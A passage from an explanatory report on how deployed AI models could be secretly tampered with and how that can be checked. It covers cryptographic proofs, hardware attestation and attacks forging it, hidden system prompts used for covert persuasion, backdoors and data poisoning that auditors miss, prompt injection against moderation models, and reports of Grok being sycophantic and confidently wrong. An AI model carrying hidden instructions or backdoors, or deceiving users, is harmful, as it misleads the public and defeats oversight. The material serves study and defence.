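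This kind of proof covers one answer, so the customer doesn't have to rely on sampling. If someone changed the weights in memory, as in the Eclypsium demonstration, the provider could no longer produce a valid proof for the result. The customer has to trust the cryptography, but not the provider or its hardware.

The obstacle to cryptographic proofs is the amount of computation they need. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues write in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) that producing a proof typically takes at least 1,000 times as much work as the calculation itself. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights, plus 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which is mainly about proving how a model was trained, reports 131 seconds for a 512-token pass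 through a model of that size, and 16 seconds for a model with 125 million weights. The tests aren't strictly comparable, but proving times do seem to be falling.

Karvonen and colleagues also cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days, which assumes a separate proof for every token. A single proof of the finished answer should take far less time, because the whole answer can be processed at once, as it is by a checking machine. Even so, two minutes for a few paragraphs from a fairly small model is too slow for a public chatbot. It might be acceptable for the occasional disputed answer, such as one that led to someone losing benefits.

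Anchuri and colleagues propose a check that cuts the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds. The provider commits to every intermediate number in the calculation. The customer's software then picks a random output, traces a random path back to the input, and checks each step along the path against the true weights. In experiments, the check always caught a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. But the guarantee covers only substantial differences in behaviour, so an edit to a single fact might get through. The check also reveals some of the model's internal numbers, which a company with a closed model may not want to share.

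### Attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment is a hardware-protected part of a processor that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. The hardware can also sign a statement about which software it has loaded, which is known as attestation. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Intel's and NVIDIA's versions work together. For a chatbot, the process could run as follows:

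1. The operator starts the software in a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor calculates a hash of the software, called a measurement.
2. The GPU starts in its own protected mode and signs a report on its state. The processor and GPU encrypt everything that passes between them.
3. The software loads the weights and compares their hash with an approved one in its settings, which are part of the measurement.
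4. The customer's program sends a new random number. The hardware signs a statement containing that number, the measurement, and the public key for the encrypted connection.
5. The customer's program confirms that the signature traces back to the chip makers and that the measurement belongs to approved software. Only then does it send the question.

The random number in the fourth step prevents the operator from replaying an old statement. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes including the key, which ties the statement to the customer's own connection. Without the key, an altered server could pass along a genuine statement from an unaltered server.

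A measurement is a string of digits, so the customer also needs to know which software it stands for. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone, uses a public log for this. Apple records the measurement of every software release in the log, which it can add to but can't secretly rewrite, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers whose measurements appear in the log can read it. If Apple, or an intruder there, built a special version for one target, the phone wouldn't send it requests unless that version was in the public log. The log doesn't prevent Apple from releasing bad software, and it helps only if somebody examines the releases.

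A company that runs models made by others would need a similar arrangement for weights. Cai and colleagues note that customers would need open-source software they can inspect and a reliable way to get the approved hashes.

### Can attestation cover the system prompt?

Hardware attestation can cover the prompt if the operator includes it in what the hardware measures. *πCreds* (2026), a system that issues credentials based on what a model finds in private data, includes both the model and the prompt in its attested settings, so a change to either one is detectable.

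Attestation would close the gap that Willison found in July 2025, when some of the instructions shaping Grok's answers were missing from the prompts xAI had published. A reader could confirm that the published text was the text in use. A company that wanted to keep its prompt secret could publish only the hash, which would show that the prompt hadn't changed but not what it contained.

The program that assembles the model's input also has to run inside the protected area, or an intruder could add a line to the input before it gets there. An agency's web software often runs on a different company's servers from the model, so attesting only the model would leave that software unprotected. Retrieved documents are another problem because they change with each question. *πCreds* handles its own data by attaching a list of permitted sources to each slot in the prompt. A benefits agency could permit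 only its own handbook, though the handbook would still need protection.

Signed receipts are easier to introduce but prove less. *AEX* (2026) proposes that providers sign a record linking each request to its answer. The record would help in a dispute over what the chatbot told someone, but it wouldn't prove which weights produced the answer or that there was no hidden prompt.

The measurement also describes the software only as it was when it loaded, so it wouldn't reveal a change an attacker made later through a flaw in it.

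### What protection costs in speed

Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 GPU with and without protection. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced total output by 3 per cent and lengthened the wait for the first word of each answer by 16 per cent. With one request at a time, output fell by 15 per cent.

On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid measured a performance loss of 1 to 3 per cent with well-configured software. With standard software, the loss was 30 to 40 per cent in some set-ups, mainly because each instruction to the GPU has to cross an encrypted channel. Bundling the instructions removes most of the delay. Asad and Grunseid work for the company Confidential.ai and so may have an interest in making the loss look small, but they report the bad results too. They didn't measure how long attestation takes or test whether the protection works.

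### Attacks on the protected hardware

In 2025, researchers published two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both to the decision to have the processor encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled result. TEE.fail records the scrambled data as it passes and uses the repetitions to work out secrets. Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to the same place in memory and exploits the overlap.

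The secrets can include the key that signs attestations. With it, an attacker can vouch for software that isn't running. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged a statement with nonsensical measurements that passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack also breaks attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that the protected area on the main processor controls how the GPU is configured.

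The attack is quick once the attacker has access to the machine. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, cites a figure of three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives about 15. The attacker also has to control the operating system's kernel. Intel and AMD say their products aren't designed to withstand physical attacks. The memory encryption is built into the chip, so a software update can't repair it.

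*TEE Anchor* points out that well-guarded data centres are harder to attack this way, since someone has to install the device. That is reassuring if the threat is a foreign intelligence service or a remote hacker, but much less so if the customer suspects the provider, which employs the guards and controls the kernel. For now, attestation is better evidence that intruders haven't tampered with the model than that the provider hasn't.

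*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone, without physical access, to take over the security processor inside AMD's EPYC Milan server chips. They then extracted the secret seed used to derive the chip's attestation keys. Milan dates from 2021, so a cautious customer could accept attestations only from newer chips, but would have to set up its software to do that.

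An agency could combine attestation with recalculation, so that someone who forged an attestation would still have to get altered answers past a separate machine that rechecks a random sample. No method in the table shows that the approved model was honest to begin with.

| Check | What a pass shows | Whom or what one has to trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers with a reference copy | Answers to the auditor's questions resemble the promised model's; rare changes can escape | The source of the reference copy, and the provider not to treat test questions differently | Under $0.16 in API charges for 200 requests with *API-TAIL*, plus running the reference copy |
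| Hourly monitoring | The model behaves much as it did when monitoring began | Whoever ran the service at the start, and the provider not to recognise the monitor | About $0.14 a year per endpoint, where the API reports probabilities |
| Recalculating a sample of real answers | The approved weights would have produced the sampled answers from the recorded inputs | The checking machine and whoever keeps the records | Less computing per answer than writing it, plus storage and a shared seed |
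| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer from this input | The cryptography, and whoever approved the weights | About two minutes for 512 tokens with a 13-billion-weight model |
| Attestation | The hardware loaded approved software, including the weights and prompt if the operator had them measured | The chip makers, everyone with physical access to the machine, and whoever reviewed the software | 1 to 3 per cent of output if well configured, up to 40 per cent if not |

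## What could a tampered model do on social media?

Unlike the benefits agency's chatbot, some models on social platforms affect people who never ask them a question. These models rank the posts in each user's feed, help remove posts that break the rules, and draft corrections that appear under users' posts.

### Ranking and removing posts

A ranking model estimates how likely a user is to read, like or share each available post, and the platform shows the highest-scoring posts first. An attacker could slightly lower the scores of posts on one subject. This would not require any false statements, and users would have no normal feed to compare theirs with because every feed is different.

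An employee who works on the ranking system, an intruder on the platform's servers, or a company that supplies the model could do this. Outside researchers have some chance of detecting it. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* describes an audit that found partisan skews in the political content TikTok recommended. But an audit like this doesn't reveal the cause of a skew, and ordinary ranking produces skews too. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a chronological feed. The ranking favoured more partisan and hostile posts, which left readers feeling worse about the other side.

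Platform owners also change how they rank posts for business reasons. In January 2018, Facebook began giving less prominence to Pages, the accounts of businesses and organisations. The share of political posts in users' feeds changed immediately, and the change lasted, according to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026). An outsider who saw a similar change would have trouble telling whether a tampered model or a new company policy had caused it.

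Tampering with a moderation model is a more direct way to silence people. An altered model might classify posts about one protest as spam. People whose posts vanished would probably complain, but if the platform showed their posts to fewer users instead, they might conclude that nobody was interested. Outsiders may also be able to interfere, because a language model has to read a post to judge it, and the post can contain a prompt injection.

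### Grok as a fact-checker

X users often ask Grok whether a post is true, and it usually answers publicly within seconds. "@grok is this true" was the most common message to the chatbot in its first six months on the platform, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. A later version of the paper lowers the figure to 1.56 million.

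Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Who gets Grokked the most?* that tens of thousands of people were asking Grok for fact-checks every day by March 2026. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected a random tenth of the requests from January and February that used one of four English phrases, such as "is this true". Their sample of 47,899 requests implies about 8,100 a day for those phrases alone.

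The accuracy of the answers is hard to measure because professional fact-checkers often disagree. Renault and his co-authors first reported that Grok's answers matched a human fact-checker's on 54.5 per cent of 100 posts, while the fact-checkers matched each other on 64.0 per cent. In the later version, covering 188 posts, Grok 3 matched a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3 per cent of the time. These figures are for 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Wack and Warren compared some of Grok's early 2026 answers with Perplexity's. Perplexity agreed with 84 per cent of the "true" verdicts it could assess and 80 per cent of the "false" ones, though two models can make the same mistake.

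Grok is least reliable during breaking news. Mantzarlis lists false answers it gave confidently about the Bondi Beach attack, the killing of Alex Pretti and American strikes on Iran. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes similar problems that June.

Someone who could change Grok's prompt or weights could make it confirm a false rumour or deny a true report. Of the posts that Grok judged either true or false in Wack and Warren's data, it called 51.4 per cent true, so people often ask about posts that are probably accurate. A false denial might be especially hard to correct, because X displays crowd-sourced Community Notes that say a post is misleading, but not notes that confirm one. Contributors would have to attach a note to Grok's reply instead, and notes on replies are very rare. Of the 5,384 replies that people had asked Grok about, one had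 a visible note.

Only 30 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers often have little besides the answer itself to judge it by. However, *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), a study of 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025, found that Grok's replies rarely reached anyone beyond the person who had asked. Of those exchanges, 17.8 per cent were requests to verify something, and 76.8 per cent of users asked only once. A single false answer would therefore mislead few people, but an altered model could repeat it to everyone who asked about the same claim.

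Because Grok's replies are public, outsiders can audit them more easily than a private chatbot's. Indicator runs a dashboard showing which posts attract the most fact-check requests and what Grok typically answers. A sudden reversal on a popular claim would be visible there, but a false answer about a local candidate might never appear if only a few people requested a fact-check.

### Who writes Community Notes now?

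Volunteers write and rate Community Notes, and X's scoring software selects which ones to display. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* explains that the software infers each rater's political leaning from their past ratings. It displays a note only if raters from both sides find it helpful, so one political bloc can't simply outvote the other.

X began accepting notes written by AI programs in September 2025. In the early months, eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 per cent of the notes visible each day, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 per cent in the first three weeks of May 2026.

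The largest of these writers, the Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. It uses two versions of Grok to draft notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, a 2026 paper by Miller, Baxter and colleagues at SpaceXAI, reports that the program wrote 52 per cent of the notes that X displayed in June 2026. On 42 per cent of posts with a visible note, only AI programs had proposed a note. X also has a newer system, described in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), in which Grok writes a first draft and contributors suggest improvements.

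Human raters still choose which notes appear, so a tampered Community Writer couldn't publish a falsehood by itself. About ten people would have to rate the note, and raters who usually disagree with each other would have to like it. A false note with a plausible source might occasionally get through.

An attacker might do more damage by making the program skip certain posts. Before drafting anything, the Community Writer uses a filter to pick out posts that seem likely to earn a note. In June the filter discarded about 83 per cent of the 682,889 posts in the largest stream the program received. If someone altered the filter to discard posts by one politician, the program would draft no notes on them, and raters would have no draft to object to. Volunteers could still write notes on those posts, but the notes might arrive later or not at all, which could let the posts spread further. Miller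 and colleagues cite research in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared.

X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring software, so outsiders can recalculate which notes should have appeared. Few other systems on a social platform allow such a check. The check comes late because X releases data on each note's status after 48 hours. The Community Writer's code is public too, but published code, like Grok's published prompts in 2025, doesn't prove what is running. The same company's models also answer users and draft notes, so a change to their shared weights could affect both the answers and the notes.

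Outsiders can influence the notes without tampering with anything. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address can set up an AI note writer, although it must pass automated quality checks on 50 notes before raters see its work. X hasn't publicly identified the people behind these accounts or the models they use, according to R Street Institute. Raters could also act together to suppress chosen notes, and *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which 5 to 20 per cent of them could do so. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) suggests that a sudden drop in published notes for one side might reveal such a campaign, but analysts would first need a reliable way to tell which side each note favours.

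### How far could an altered chatbot move opinion?

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the closest test so far of a secretly altered system prompt. The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject would fit naturally. The others had an unaltered chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

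Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's answers vary), while one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If a question about a payment of $1,500 a month had been a ballot, the covert arguments would have shifted about 1 vote in 100 and the open conversation about 21. The estimate for the covert arguments is uncertain, with a margin of error from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

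The altered chatbot seldom had an opportunity to raise basic income, and did so in about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Forty per cent of its users never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. But rarity is only part of the explanation. Participants whose earlier chats suggested they would give the chatbot the most opportunities had more than twice as many conversations containing persuasive content as those expected to give it the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. A passing mention may be too weak to persuade. The sentences about basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

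Users of the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company would have to push harder to persuade more people, which would drive customers away and make the effort easier to detect. This should deter a company more than it deters an intruder or a foreign state, which may not care whether the platform loses customers.

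In a smaller test in the same study, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and secretly told some copies to present social media favourably. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as the covert arguments about basic income, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. A hidden slant seems to work much better when the conversation is already about the subject, as it is when someone asks Grok about a post. Renault and his co-authors also ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

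*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive AI can be once somebody agrees to talk. In most of the experiments, paid participants discussed British policy questions with an AI model or a person. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved people's agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI models moved it 4.6 points more. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI model raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

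The AI models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they give. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell when a partner was making things up. A model that an attacker altered to argue from invented facts might therefore remain almost as persuasive.

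The effect, however, had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The conversations also lasted a median of 14 minutes, and few people outside a paid study choose to discuss politics with a chatbot for that long. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation.

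### Slanted feeds and slanted suggestions

A ranking model can show political posts to a user who hasn't brought up politics. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid X users in the summer of 2023 to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological. In total, 4,965 people completed the study.

Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved several of their opinions in a conservative direction. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view President Zelensky positively. Their party allegiance and hostility towards the other party did not change measurably.

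Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing in the chronological feed. This may help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effect. If a tampered ranking model worked the same way, replacing it wouldn't undo all the damage.

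The experiment tested X's ordinary algorithm in 2023, and its main result comes from about 1,200 people who had chosen an unusual setting. Results from other platforms differ. The YouTube experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found little change from brief exposure to slanted recommendations.

Search and writing tools can also influence opinion. Gauthier and colleagues cite research in which the order of search results affected political beliefs. *Reactive Writers* (2026) cites experiments in which writing assistants that made biased suggestions changed what people wrote and what they believed afterwards. On a social platform, other users would read the biased text as the writer's own opinion.

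### False facts and emergencies

Most of these experiments measure opinions, but a false fact can do harm without changing anyone's opinion. If a chatbot tells a voter that the polls close at six when they actually close at eight, the voter may stay home and still support the same candidate. None of the persuasion experiments measured how often people would act on an answer like this. They also didn't measure the effect of a platform hiding accurate posts, which could leave people unaware that the information exists.

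In an emergency, a correction may come too late to prevent harm from a false answer about an evacuation route or the safety of tap water. Among the posts in Wack and Warren's data that received a note, the median note came half an hour after someone first asked Grok about the post. According to R Street Institute, notes that received a verdict then took a median of about six hours to get it, whether a person or an AI program wrote them.

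An attacker could also hide among the manipulated content already on social media. Such content spread much further during the 2026 war with Iran than in earlier conflicts, according to *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), a report by ASL19, a group that promotes internet freedom in Iran.

### TikTok's safeguards

In 2024, Congress passed a law ordering TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell TikTok's American business or face a ban, partly to prevent the Chinese government from using the app's algorithm to influence its 170 million American users. According to Fortune (2025), US officials had warned that such manipulation would be difficult to detect.

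In January 2026, ByteDance moved TikTok's US operations into a joint venture, TikTok USDS. ByteDance kept just under 20 per cent, while the software company Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX took 15 per cent each (Fortune, 2026). ByteDance also kept the intellectual property rights to the algorithm (Lv, 2025), which it licenses to the venture. In September 2025, a spokesperson for the House committee on China had said that any algorithm shared with ByteDance would break the law.

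According to its announcement, available from Silver Lake, the venture is responsible for retraining, testing and updating the recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Oracle hosts the algorithm in its US cloud and helps the venture review source code. The venture also decides what content to remove. Oracle had inspected TikTok before the deal. TikTok (2025) described secure centres where Oracle and independent inspectors could examine the recommendation systems, the app, the software behind it and components from other companies.

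Senator Edward Markey (2026) questioned these safeguards in a letter to the venture in May. TikTok's algorithms contain an estimated two billion lines of code, and Oracle once estimated that reviewing the source code would take three years. Reviewers would also have to distinguish malicious adjustments from ordinary commercial ones. Markey cites a Justice Department official who concluded that code review could not establish that TikTok's features would serve only harmless purposes. He also imagines ByteDance hiding a malicious change in an urgent security update. The venture would then have to either leave users exposed during a long review or install the update without one.

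Code review is also limited because much of what a recommendation model favours depends on its weights, which reviewers can't read line by line. Training a new model from random numbers would remove any preference hidden in ByteDance's weights. If the venture only trained ByteDance's model further, a backdoor might survive, as some did in the experiments on language models. Markey asked which models the venture would retrain and whether ByteDance would still design or train any of them. Even a new model would learn from users whose habits the old algorithm had helped to form.

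Tech Policy Press criticises the agreement for giving independent researchers no access to check for Chinese manipulation. The safeguards focus on ByteDance and China, but researchers who could sample the recommendations might also detect a slant introduced by the new owners or an intruder.

### Is the danger overstated?

A tampered model may have little influence on social media users. They have other sources of news, and someone who doubts Grok can read the other replies. The eight-week experiment suggests that people are hard to influence covertly even when they use a chatbot regularly. A platform's owner can also slant its feed or chatbot openly, so an attacker may add little to the influence owners already have.

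The argument about owners works only if people know about the slant. Users can then leave or discount what they read, and journalists can hold the company responsible. But *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders know little about how providers configure their assistants or how often they change the settings. Some of the owners' influence may therefore be as hidden as tampering, which strengthens the case for independent audits.

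Other sources protect people best when many reporters cover a claim and there is time to check it. They help less against a lie about a minor candidate or a false answer during a flood.

Small effects can also matter in local elections. If 100,000 people vote and a fifth of them use an altered chatbot, a 1-point shift among those users is 200 votes, enough to decide a close race. Velez and colleagues expect covert persuasion to work less well on polarised issues and in prominent elections, so it may have the best chance in obscure local contests, where the fewest people would be looking for it.

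## What could a tampered model do to federal information?

A slanted feed or chatbot reaches social media users directly, but in the federal government, an official usually reads a model's output before anyone acts on it. The official may catch a mistake. If the official misses it, the mistake carries the agency's authority, and colleagues pass it on as the agency's own work.

### How a small bias becomes a decision

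Some federal chatbots deal with the public, such as the one that answers the Social Security Administration's phones. Suppose somebody altered it to tell a few callers, wrongly, that they couldn't apply for disability benefits because they work part-time. An applicant whom an official wrongly rejects gets a letter and can appeal, but a caller who never applies has no decision to appeal. The only trace of the false answer would be a recording or transcript, if the agency keeps one. If one caller in 1,000 got the false answer, a supervisor who read 200 transcripts at random would have about an 18 per cent chance of finding an example.

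Agencies can also use models to sort public comments. They generally have to invite comments on a proposed regulation and respond to the significant ones, and a controversial proposal can attract tens of thousands of comments. If a model groups them by theme, officials may read its summary of each theme and only a few of the originals. A tampered model could file a strong technical objection under "general opposition", where nobody would answer it. The person who made the objection might notice and ask a court to send the regulation back to the agency, and the original comment would be good evidence. But going to court costs money, and the agency would already have made its decision.

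A model might decide which benefit claims staff look at first. A small bias could delay one group's claims without changing any outcomes, so again nobody would have a wrong decision to appeal. Staff could check the model by sorting a sample of claims again by hand. Suppose a sound model puts 5 per cent of claims in the wrong queue and a tampered one puts 7 per cent there. In a sample of 500 claims, staff would expect 25 errors from the sound model and 35 from the tampered one. Chance typically moves such a count by about five, so they could easily miss the difference. In a sample of 5,000, they would expect 250 errors or 350, and chance would typically move the count by only about 15, so anyone who knew the normal rate would clearly see the difference.

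Many officials use general-purpose assistants through shared platforms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, runs one called USAi. The Pentagon's equivalent, GenAI.mil, is meant for a workforce of about three million, though many may rarely use it.

A dispute in early 2026 showed how many agencies can depend on one supplier. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA told agencies that USAi would suspend Anthropic's models immediately. At least a dozen agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs, blocked, suspended or refused the models, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). If someone had tampered with a model these agencies shared,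 the same bias could have affected all of them at once.

Staff often use an AI assistant to summarise documents. An analyst might get a summary of a 60-page report, use it in a memo, and send the memo to a deputy, whose own assistant cuts it to a paragraph for the head of the agency. If the first summary leaves out a warning, nobody further up sees it. Checking the summary for accuracy wouldn't reveal the omission, because every statement in it could be true. Someone who had read the report, or who followed the memo's reference back to it, could catch the omission.

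A model's supplier may be unable to help detect tampering. Anthropic makes Claude Gov, a version of its model for national security users, and can't see the Pentagon's prompts to it or the risk scores that its monitoring software records. This keeps government secrets from the company, but it also means that only the government and its contractors can look for strange answers.

In intelligence work, a model's bias can be especially hard to recognise because nobody knows the right answer. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and by January 2026 the terms for Pentagon users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence with it. Claude was once the only model the military used for sensitive intelligence and combat operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*.

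In Eclypsium's demonstration, an altered model gave a higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. If tampering raised the figure from 10 to 15 per cent, an analyst might find 15 per cent reasonable and include it in a report that influences where the navy sends its ships. Estimates from other agencies would normally provide a check, but if their analysts used the same model, those estimates might be wrong in the same direction, and the agreement would make the figure look better supported than it was. Satellite images and reports from human sources are a better check, provided someone examines them without using the model.

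### Do officials catch wrong advice?

The US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and says that humans make the final decisions, Fox News reported. The more often people reject wrong advice, the more protection this gives. In the experiment by Gosciak and colleagues, a wrong suggestion cut caseworkers' accuracy on the easiest questions by two-thirds, so a worker who normally got nine out of ten right would get three.

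Intelligence analysts might do better than those caseworkers, because they have more training in doubting their sources and can usually compare several. But they can't look up the probability of an invasion the way a caseworker can look up the rule on cash gifts in a handbook. The experiment is therefore only a rough guide to how federal officials would behave.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect. If two officials each independently caught 60 per cent of false statements, 16 per cent would get past both. In practice more would probably get through, because a second reader tends to assume that the first has checked the facts, and the same plausible statement may convince both.

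Officials notice when a model refuses to answer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its contractors to fix this, and the federal court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record to suggest that the agency suspected malice. A tampered model that answered every question but got some slightly wrong would give staff much less reason to complain.

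### Grok in the government

In July 2025, the month Grok praised Hitler on X, xAI announced Grok for Government and a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It said any federal agency could now buy its products through the General Services Administration (GSA). A few days earlier, FedScoop had reported that GSA's programmers seemed to be preparing to add Grok to the agency's own AI app. Two House Democrats then wrote to GSA that they feared agencies might adopt Grok without the required privacy and security checks, according to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok’s use in government*.

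Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's model on the Pentagon's network. By late February, news outlets had reported an agreement to use Grok in classified systems as well.

The warnings about Grok come mainly from a *Wall Street Journal* article of 27 February, which relied heavily on anonymous officials. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator on the Armed Services Committee, quoted the article in a letter to Hegseth. According to the article, a classified review by the National Security Agency (NSA) found security concerns about Grok that other models did not raise. People who had reviewed Grok for the government also said it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning. Wilkins, in *Government Insiders Concerned by Musk's Erratic and Sycophantic Grok*, cites the same article as reporting that GSA considered Grok too eager to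 please and too easy to manipulate.

Warren's letter is public, but it repeats the newspaper on these points, so it doesn't confirm them independently. The NSA's review remains classified, and outsiders can't tell what its staff tested or how large the difference between models was. The account is specific enough to take seriously, but much weaker evidence than a published test.

The claim about data poisoning is also ambiguous. Someone who can only question a finished model can't measure how easily an attacker could plant material in its training data, because that depends on how xAI collects and filters the data. The testers may have meant that Grok too readily accepted false statements in the documents or search results it was given. The Pentagon could reduce that problem by controlling what Grok reads on a closed network, but it doesn't control xAI's training data.

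The evidence that someone has tampered with Grok is firmer, because xAI itself announced the unauthorised edit of May 2025. But that edit affected the public chatbot on X. Whether an xAI employee could do the same to the Pentagon's copy depends on who controls its prompt and who can log in to the machines it runs on.

Six Democratic senators had written to Hegseth on 9 February about Grok's record of antisemitic and sexual content, the privacy of service members' data, and whether X or other companies would see the Pentagon's prompts (Office of Senator Jon Ossoff, 2026). Their letter did not mention tampering. Five weeks later, Warren asked what would protect Grok from data poisoning, whether the Pentagon had done its usual testing, and whether it had required xAI to address the concerns of the NSA and GSA. She requested answers by 30 March, along with a copy of the agreement.

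xAI's main public response to the incidents of 2025 was to promise closer control of Grok's prompt and answers. The Pentagon's main public demand of its AI suppliers that winter was that they accept "any lawful use" of their models. This demand governs what the military may do with a model and has no bearing on whether someone else could alter it.

### Could Anthropic alter Claude during a military operation?

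Anthropic rejected that demand and kept its contractual bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk. The Washington Examiner explained that the government normally reserves this label for foreign companies.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case for the label in a four-page memo. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

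Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector work, replied in a court declaration that the company can't access, alter or shut down Claude after handing it to the Pentagon or a contractor. The model's weights don't change with use. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before replacing the old one.

On this narrow question, the evidence favours Anthropic. Ramasamy works for the company, but the Pentagon and its contractors control the systems and were well placed to contradict him. The government offered no evidence against his account. Its argument also changed. On 17 March, Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually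 wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

Other people can still change a deployed model. Administrators at the Pentagon, the contractor or the cloud company may have the necessary access, and an intruder who stole their passwords would have the same access. Removing Anthropic as a supplier does not change that.

The risk from new versions is harder to dismiss. Anthropic could in principle train a model with a backdoor, and the Pentagon's tests might miss it. The Northern District of California observed that the government never explained in its record why testing would be insufficient. Research on backdoors provides a reason, since Lamerton and Roger's auditors mostly failed to find a planted loyalty by asking questions. But that finding also applies to models from xAI, Google and every other supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than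 any other "black box" model.

Only a judgement about Anthropic's intentions remained. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, suggested to the appeals court in May that the main issue was trust, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). She pointed to the company's "increasingly hostile posture" in negotiations and the prospect of new restrictions.

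The government's conduct suggests that it did not seriously expect sabotage. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Anthropic had also stated its objections openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which a company planning sabotage would be unlikely to do.

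Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a better argument for the government. He says a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. That uncertainty can exist even if the supplier is honest. It is a sensible reason to choose a different company, but not evidence that Anthropic would secretly alter its model.

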